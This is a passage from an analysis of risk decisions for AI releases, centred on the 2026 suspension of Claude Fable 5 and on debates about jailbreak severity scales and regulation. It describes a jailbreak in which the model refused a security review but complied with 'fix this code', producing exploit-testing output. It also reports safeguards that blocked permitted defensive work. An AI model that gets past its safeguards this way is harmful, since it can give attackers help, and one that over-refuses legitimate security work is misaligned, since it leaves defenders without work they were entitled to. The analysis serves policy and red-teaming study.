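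In the release example, safeguarded release is the natural plan to examine, and it fails against an expert group. The developer might add monitoring, and restrict access to vetted users if it sees signs of such a group. Suppose monitoring adds 2 to the loss in every state and catches the group in time with probability q, and that catching it reduces the loss from 80 to 50. The losses are then 12, 22 and 82 − 30q. If q is two thirds, the last figure is 62 and the largest regret is 12, compared with 30 for safeguarded release alone.

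The revised plan has a lower largest regret than the original whenever q is above one in fifteen. A developer can judge whether q passes that threshold much more easily than how many expert groups exist, though it isn't trivial, because a careful group would ask few suspicious questions. An analyst who trusted the original weights would still reject the monitoring, because when q is two thirds it raises the expected loss of safeguarded release from 11.6 to 13.4.

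Robust decision making is limited by the model it uses. Thousands of runs will never reveal a method of attack that nobody programmed in. The approach also has no fixed rule for how much an improvement in a bad state is worth. Lempert's group often used regret to compare plans, and Chernoff's objection applies to choices made that way.

### The critique of info-gap theory

In info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the decision-maker starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. For each option, they ask how wrong the estimate could be before the option might fall short of that result, and they choose the option that tolerates the largest error. Conservation biologists, among others, have used the theory where data are scarce.

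The share e can serve as the measure of error. For an acceptable loss K, the robustness of an option is

the largest e for which (1 − e) · expected loss + e · largest loss ≤ K

| Acceptable loss K | Open release | Safeguarded release | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **0.15** | 0.12 | Fails |
| 30 | 0.25 | **0.27** | Fails |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.56 | **1.00** |

A developer willing to accept a loss of 20 chooses open release, while one willing to accept a loss of 50 limits access to vetted users. The looser standard leads to the more cautious choice because only a loose standard leaves room for large errors in the estimate, and vetting works best when errors are large.

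The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has been the theory's most persistent critic. He argues that it is a form of maximin applied to the neighbourhood of the estimate, not the new approach to severe uncertainty that its supporters describe. His more damaging objection is that under severe uncertainty the estimate may be little better than a guess, and an option that tolerates errors near a bad guess may do terribly at the true value. Ben-Haim denies that the method is just maximin, because the decision-maker never has to say how large the error could be. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't address the objection that the estimate itself may be bad.

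The release example shows how much the starting point can matter. With an acceptable loss of 20 and the original weights, open release tolerates the most error. With starting weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, its expected loss is 26, so it fails before the developer has allowed for any error, while safeguarded release passes at 17. The same criticism applies to the ambiguity set built around the original weights, at least when e is small. A developer can reduce the problem by repeating the calculation with the starting weights that its critics prefer and checking whether the choice changes.

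## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had about a day to decide whether Claude Fable 5, which was already in public use, was too dangerous to leave online. It had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, and its main evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, and the two are the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, without the safeguards against cyberattacks, to a small group of vetted security teams and infrastructure companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. It made Fable 5 available to the public with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, even though Anthropic had set them to catch some harmless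 requests too.

An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first attempt. Anthropic thought ruling out such jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could catch attackers before they used one widely, and it began keeping all traffic for 30 days to help catch them. This reasoning resembles the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which also relies on delaying attackers and responding quickly.

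### From release to withdrawal

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people could get past Fable's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026) reported that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

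On Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with officials, including the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a general jailbreak, but did not persuade them. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that, according to Fortune (2026), required government approval before the company could make either model available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*,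 calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The two sides, often through unnamed sources, gave reporters different versions of what had happened.

| Point in dispute | Officials' version | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway | The government knew the plans and approved the release, or at least did not object |
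| Warning on 12 June | Officials spent hours urging the company to act | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| Response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve it |
| Chinese access | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had got in | The White House never raised this with the company |

It is also unclear how much the government was asking for. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, a request that concerned only one bypass. Three days after the order, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) listed a far more demanding way to end the suspension, which was to make sure that nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models at all, and noted that this might be impossible.

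### The case for pulling the model

The government had good reason to treat a small bypass as a warning of larger ones. Only Fable's safeguards keep its users from the abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the AI Security Institute tests hacking ability. If one team could get a forbidden answer within two days of release, a foreign intelligence service with more time might get much better ones. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done.

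Amazon, which gave the warning, also stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Proof that a bypass worked would not show how far it reached, but officials could not be sure that it reached no further than Amazon's researchers had tested.

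A temporary suspension is easier to defend than a permanent ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that suspending Fable for a few weeks does 10 units of harm however serious the bypass is. Leaving it online does no harm if the bypass is minor and 100 units if it leads to the full abilities of Mythos. Minimax regret favours suspension, because its largest regret is 10, compared with 90 for leaving the model online. A risk analyst who weighs harms by their probability would also favour suspension if the chance of the bad case was above 10%. Neither argument requires safeguards to be perfect. Sacks said the administration hoped Fable would return as soon as Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

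The bypass doesn't explain the whole order. Glasswing partners already had Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so a hole in Fable's safeguards gave the government no new reason to stop them using it. Worries about who had access fit that part of the order better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the controls came partly from suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. About two weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls over access to Mythos by a foreign company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that this company, a global telecoms firm, had lost its access and that the threat had been unnecessary.

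### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's defence was mainly about uplift. On 12 June it said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, that the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in fuller tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

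These results are strong evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous out of Fable. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the flaws were easy enough for Haiku to exploit, so the results don't show whether Fable was working at the level of Haiku or of Mythos. Testing that would require using the same technique on code with flaws that only Mythos can find. In the notation for attackers' strategies, Amazon measured h(a, s) for one strategy on easy targets, while officials were worried about the largest value over all strategies and targets. The Amazon report could not settle that question for either side, though Anthropic could point to thousands of hours of red-teaming in the weeks before launch.

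The exploit code also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own rules. In a list published after Fable's return, Anthropic includes exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable should block, though it allows some searching for flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic calls the Amazon case borderline and says the work was routine and defensive. A safeguard can fail to stop a request it was meant to stop without causing harm. If that happened here, it is easier to defend the claim that the failure didn't matter than the claim that the classifiers worked as intended.

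Anthropic also objected more broadly to the standard it believed the government had applied. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. The arithmetic supports this. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. With 200 million users and the earlier invented rate of one serious jailbreak hunter per ten million, the developer should expect about 20 of them. If most of them can find at least a narrow bypass, well-protected and badly protected models will both fail a rule against any bypass, so the rule can't help anyone choose between them.

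A formal result now supports the same side. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's NIST, published a proof that month that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proof as an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It rules out perfect safeguards but doesn't show how hard it is to get past good ones. The theorem would hold whether a successful prompt took a state laboratory five years to find or a teenager an afternoon, and Anthropic's strategy depends entirely on that difference.

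### What the outside experts had seen

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She appears to have been the only outside expert who read it before the public argument over the order began. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

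Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that this was a bypass. People who defend software need to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and she argued that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for targets. Moussouris accepted that the ability is useful to both sides but thought defenders would gain more, particularly as attackers could get it from foreign and open-weight models anyway.

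On 14 June, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director, as SC Media reported. About 100 people eventually signed it, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Sophos. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the reported technique produced only secure code review.

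According to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. They were well placed to judge what defenders use AI for and what other models can do, the subjects of most of their letter. But they presumably had to rely on her description and Anthropic's for what the researchers had obtained from Fable. Moussouris had read the report, but one of the parties had invited her to do so. None of the signatories had the government's intelligence about possible Chinese access, if any useful intelligence existed.

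A large group of security specialists argued that a break was not enough reason to withdraw the model, and that officials should ask what an attacker would gain from the break. They argued this even though their field teaches them to assume a capable attacker and to distrust a defence that someone has broken. Security researchers at Amazon were among those who raised the alarm, and the National Cyber Director was among the officials who wanted the model withdrawn. Professional background didn't predict which framing people used in this case, though many of the signatories also wanted the tool back for their own work.

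Some of the order's critics wanted strong regulation. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export limits on advanced models might sometimes be justified, but only through a transparent, risk-based process with consistent standards. Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear rules. They objected partly because nobody outside the administration could tell which threat model the order was based on.

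### The terms of the return

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, credits Reuters with the first report and gives the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced. Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

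These terms are promises to find problems and respond quickly, and they don't require a model that nobody can jailbreak. A developer can keep them even if somebody finds a new jailbreak every week. Whatever officials had asked for on 12 June, they settled for something close to the strategy Anthropic had described at launch, with more government involvement.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is for one known attack, and Nasr and colleagues found that such block rates can fall sharply when attackers adapt. Even with the same technique, if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic could ban that user first, and it says that the few answers that do get through lack the detail an attacker would need. According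 to Anthropic, which is the public's source for this verdict, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covers the old safeguards, the department had shut down a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she wrote that it had. She expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive too, to avoid the same treatment.

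### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The two sides had argued about whether the bypass was serious without agreeing on what "serious" meant. Anthropic therefore began drafting a common scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an outline on 30 June and then a fuller version, which it labels an early draft. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

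Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The last column of the table gives the closest terms in the probability-weighted sum: attempts (n), added chance of success (q) and harm per success (d).

| Axis | What earns a high score | Closest terms |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at the level of a human expert, well beyond existing tools | q and d |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | n and d |
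| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who has the technique needs little effort or skill with language models to build an attack | n and q |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy to find | n |

Expected harm comes from multiplying such factors, whereas the scale adds them. The two can agree if the scores are logarithms, because

log(n · q · d) = log n + log q + log d

and Anthropic does describe the scale as logarithmic in spirit. But a point then has to stand for the same multiple on every axis. Suppose one point of capability gain means ten times the harm, while one point of discoverability means three times as many users. A jailbreak that scores 4 and 0 on these axes has the same total as one that scores 2 and 2, if the other scores match, yet it is 10,000 / 900, or about 11 times, as harmful. The draft also has no axis for how many people want to carry out an attack. It estimates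 how many *could* use a jailbreak, which is only part of n.

Other parts of the scale come from worst-case reasoning. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but never lower. They might raise it because the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another one. They might also raise it because a single output is alarming enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow and unreliable.

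The scale needs this discretion because some attackers are rare but highly capable. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0 for discoverability, which is reasonable if the concern is ordinary criminals, but a state team can spend those months. If the jailbreak gave that team a capability no other model could provide, the summed score would understate the danger, and someone would have to notice and raise the level.

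A score of 0 for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers through a widely used piece of Java software. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would get a serious rating. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

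This is clearly right for Log4Shell, but it is harder to accept when the tools that catch up are other AI models. If a rival releases an unprotected model that can find the same unknown flaws as a jailbroken Fable, the score for jailbreaking Fable falls even though attackers have become more dangerous. This is the moving-baseline problem of marginal risk. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, "fix this code" would also be CJS-0, because every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even though the technique is now famous and takes only three words. An official who doubted that account would have to challenge the score for capability gain, so with the scale the two sides would at least have known where they disagreed.

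The security newsletter Resilient Cyber welcomed the 30 June outline but compared it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. American federal agencies used those ratings for years to decide how quickly to fix each flaw. The ratings measure how bad a flaw could be but don't account for whether anyone is exploiting it, and the newsletter cites research that found choosing by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A later system estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, and by the newsletter's figures, it can reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced severity-based deadlines with a method that considers exploitation and context.

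There is no comparable record of attacks on which to base a jailbreak scale yet, though developers who monitor their own services could start compiling such a record. Resilient Cyber also argues that scores should reflect what the model can access, because the same jailbreak matters far more in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

The newsletter also raises a concern about who maintains the scale. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws (the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project). The concern applies most to capability gain, because a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding that other tools can do the same. If it scores that axis at 0, the rule against lowering a level has no effect.

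## Why practitioners disagree

A severity scale might have shortened the argument over Fable 5 but wouldn't have ended it. Two people can agree on how many attackers exist, how skilled they are and how often they succeed, and still disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, often because they are answering different questions.

### One classifier and three questions

Suppose a developer builds a classifier that screens biology questions. The developer hires 20 red-teamers about as capable as the novices it worries about and gives each of them 40 hours (the figures are invented). One of them finds a universal jailbreak.

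An engineer looking for flaws will call this test useful because it found one in the classifier that somebody can now fix. It doesn't matter yet how many real attackers would have found the flaw. At this stage, it does little harm to assume a brilliant attacker, since the worst result is a longer list of repairs.

A pass mark has to mean the same thing whoever runs the test, so it needs a fixed level of attacker skill and a fixed number of hours. Suppose a classifier passes if fewer than a quarter of people with that skill can beat it in 40 hours. If one of 20 testers succeeds, the estimated rate is 5%, with an upper bound of about 22% at 95% confidence, so the classifier passes. A test that allowed any attacker unlimited time would probably fail every classifier on the market, good or bad.

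Deciding whether to release the model also requires knowing how fast the developer can patch, which neither the engineer nor the tester had to know. In the uplift example, novices made ten attempts a year and a model without safeguards added 416 deaths. If 5% of attackers beat the classifier immediately and the rest get nothing from the model, it adds about 21 deaths a year, well under the limit of 100. But if anyone who gets through posts the method on the first day of the year, and the developer doesn't patch it that year, the expected toll rises to 167, because there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gets through.

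Clymer and colleagues use one evaluation to find flaws, apply a pass mark and decide on release, and these purposes can conflict. Although an engineer would want to train the classifier on everything the red team tried, the developer in the safety case limits this to routine patching, because the safeguards might otherwise fit the red team's habits and look stronger in the test than they would be against other attackers.

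### Tuned estimates and narrowed classes

People also distrust different kinds of argument, because each can be adjusted to give the answer somebody wants. The original invented system added 1,040 expected deaths a year. A developer who wanted to release it could reduce the total to 90 by cutting the rate of expert attempts from 0.02 a year to 0.001. An auditor would probably notice a twentyfold change to the most important number. But the developer could instead divide the attempts, the added chance of success and the deaths per success by 2.2 each. This would give a total of 98, and each change could pass for an ordinary difference of opinion.

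Expert opinion seldom rules such changes out. Parry and colleagues' respondents disagreed so widely about the risk of a major outbreak that a developer could find a respectable expert to support almost any figure across a 200-fold range. The outline by Clymer and colleagues gives expert assessment as the only evidence at five points, including for the claim that the experts estimated the model's inputs conservatively. A real developer would presumably attach the experts' reasoning, but experts sympathetic to the developer can also supply reasoning.

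Narrowing the attacker class is an easy way to make a worst-case standard meaningless. The invented system passed once the class was restricted to novices, with no change to any measurement. Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice excludes a biology graduate and, because of its $30,000 limit, two friends with $40,000 between them. Someone who wants to stop a release can also abuse the standard by adding stronger attackers until the model fails. As Herley argued about security measures in general, a year without incidents afterwards won't prove the restriction unnecessary.

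Of these abuses, a narrowed class is the easiest for an outside auditor to detect. The auditor only has to read the definition and check who is missing, which takes an afternoon and no data. Detecting a tuned probability requires an independent estimate, and even then a gap between the two estimates doesn't show bad faith. A better test is to find the value at which the decision would change. For the invented system that is 0.0012 expert attempts a year, and the developer then has to explain why the true rate is lower. An auditor who suspects that somebody is using a worst-case standard to block a rival can apply the same standard to models already on sale. If they all fail, the standard gives no reason to block only the rival's model.

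Noticing that a class is missing doesn't show how much it matters, though, and estimating that leaves all the same room for tuning.

The auditor also needs permission to question which attackers a company has considered. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a US House draft bill under which licensed auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether its precautions are adequate. The second check is essential because a company defines its attackers in that framework, and it could fully comply with a framework that defines them badly. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* adds that auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Companies would also have to publish the risks they had assessed, with the results, before releasing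 a model, so outsiders could look for missing attackers too.

The successor to that draft, the FRONTIER Act, keeps independent audits and scales its requirements to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A competing draft, which Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October 2026, has no licences or standards for evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An evaluator competing in this way would probably accept a tuned estimate more readily than the omission of an attacker, because it is hard to show later that the estimate was indefensible.

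### The price of each mistake

Even with honest estimates, people put different prices on refusing an innocent user and helping an attacker. Let p be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, D the harm that refusing the attacker would prevent, and c the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Refusing is better on average when

p · D > (1 − p) · c, which means p > c / (c + D)

A biosecurity specialist and a web developer can use the same formula and want very different classifiers, because the harms they consider differ so much in size. Suppose a refusal costs a legitimate user $50 in lost time. In the uplift example, an unprotected model adds about 42 expected deaths per attempt, or $416 million if each life is valued at $10 million. If one refusal could prevent all of that, the AI developer should refuse whenever more than about one request in eight million comes from such an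 attacker. For help breaking into a small website, where D might be $10,000, refusing is worthwhile only if at least one request in about 200 is malicious.

A refusal can also cost much more than $50. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), for example, a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any special limits on data retention. The engineer points out that criminals simply use models without safeguards.

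KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test their own systems, but that its real-time safeguards can still block them. It describes an engineer who finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, though this is one person's account and doesn't name the Claude model involved. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported a similar worry that the June suspension had taken a tool from defenders while the Chinese developer Zhipu filled the gap with GLM-5.2. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post on Cisco's security blog, also argues that restrictive models hold back teams responding to live attacks.

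The people who pay for a mistake are often not the ones who made it.

| Mistake | Who pays | When people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a defender | A company and its customers | At once, because the defender complains |
| Refusing a researcher | Patients who get a treatment later | Perhaps never |
| Limiting a model to vetted users | Everyone without access | Gradually |
| Raising a false alarm | The developer and its users | Hard to say, since a quiet year proves little |
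| Allowing a catastrophe | Mostly people who never used the model | When it is too late |

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, but it loses sales every time it turns away a customer. An official will take the blame for a catastrophe but hardly ever for a treatment that arrived late. The two will therefore probably want different levels of caution, even after reading the same red-team report.

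False alarms, the "crying wolf" that Clymer and colleagues warn about, can also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose an evaluation flags 20 models as dangerous and only one of them is. Managers who have seen several false alarms may well overrule the correct one. Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe therefore has a reason to want accurate estimates as well as cautious ones.

Ben_N argues that precautions against biological misuse should rely less on restricting access to models. The July 2026 post accepts that the danger justifies precautions, but proposes "minimum-viable" restrictions that start with the physical steps an attacker can't avoid. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders, and governments would control dangerous materials and some laboratory equipment. Defenders would get new models early, and broad limits on access would be a last resort.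 The physical controls work regardless of which model the attacker used or how badly its safeguards failed.

Ben_N also worries about developers that keep using a model while withholding it from the public. Outsiders then get less warning of what AI can do and less time to adapt, and a model too dangerous for the public might also be too dangerous for the company's own staff.

The proposal is weakest against the people Ben_N fears most, those who already have laboratory access. An employee who can get anthrax at work, for example, doesn't need to order DNA. Ben_N raises other difficulties, including attacks that become too cheap and fast to intercept. Open-weight models may need stricter limits before release. Ben_N concedes that accepting some misuse risk for wider access would sound insane to many people, which may be why so few officials say it.

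### Who has to prove what

A safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. A law can instead let a model stay online until the government shows that it is dangerous. When attackers are rare, the choice between these starting points can decide whether a model is allowed.

The analyst who began undecided between 0.02 and 0.0002 expert attempts a year, and then counted 50 years without one, thinks there is a 27% chance that the invented system exceeds its limit of 100 deaths a year. On that estimate, the model stays off the market if the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the system is within the limit, but stays on if the government has to show that the system probably exceeds it. The evidence about expert groups is so thin that many honest estimates will fall between those two standards.

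The bill that Anthropic circulated would put the burden of proof on the government. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, according to the bill's text as reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators.

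The risk from rare attackers is hard to classify as "imminent". The hypothetical system causes one extra successful attack every 200 years, so the chance of one in any 45-day period is about one in 1,600. Its expected toll of 1,040 deaths a year is far above 50, but a judge could reasonably say that nothing is about to happen. A judge might instead treat a missing safeguard as an imminent risk in itself, so the outcome would depend on how the judge interprets the word.

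Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft by pointing out that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. "It makes sense for courts to apply a meaningful standard," he wrote, while accepting that the standard can't be so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the procedure to urgent cases in workplace and chemical safety. The hurried Fable 5 order gives his argument some support.

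The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this defence and rejects it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he calls for a rule of "take it down first and we argue about it later", because some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. He also takes the danger of abuse seriously, and would prefer a formal procedure, with a quick challenge in court, over another improvised order. He and Cimino both want a judge involved, but they disagree about whether the model should stay online while the judge decides.

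Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". According to Hashim, he objected that the court must consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but isn't required to consider the harm of leaving the model online. In the formula for refusals, this would count c and omit D, although the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion account for some of D.

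It is also unclear whether the government could still do what it did in June. Stanciuc reports that the draft would stop any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it wouldn't replace export controls, which were the basis for the Fable 5 order. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts that override state laws, and Cimino said it was probably time to revisit the risk thresholds.

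Other proposals start closer to Mowshowitz's position. Senate negotiators have discussed requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks and letting the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in court. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how strong the blocking power should be (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

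The burden of proof matters more because the developer holds most of the evidence, including red-team results and records of attempted misuse. Mowshowitz points out that under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory. A test the developer never ran counts against it if it has to show safety, but helps keep the model online if the government has to show danger.
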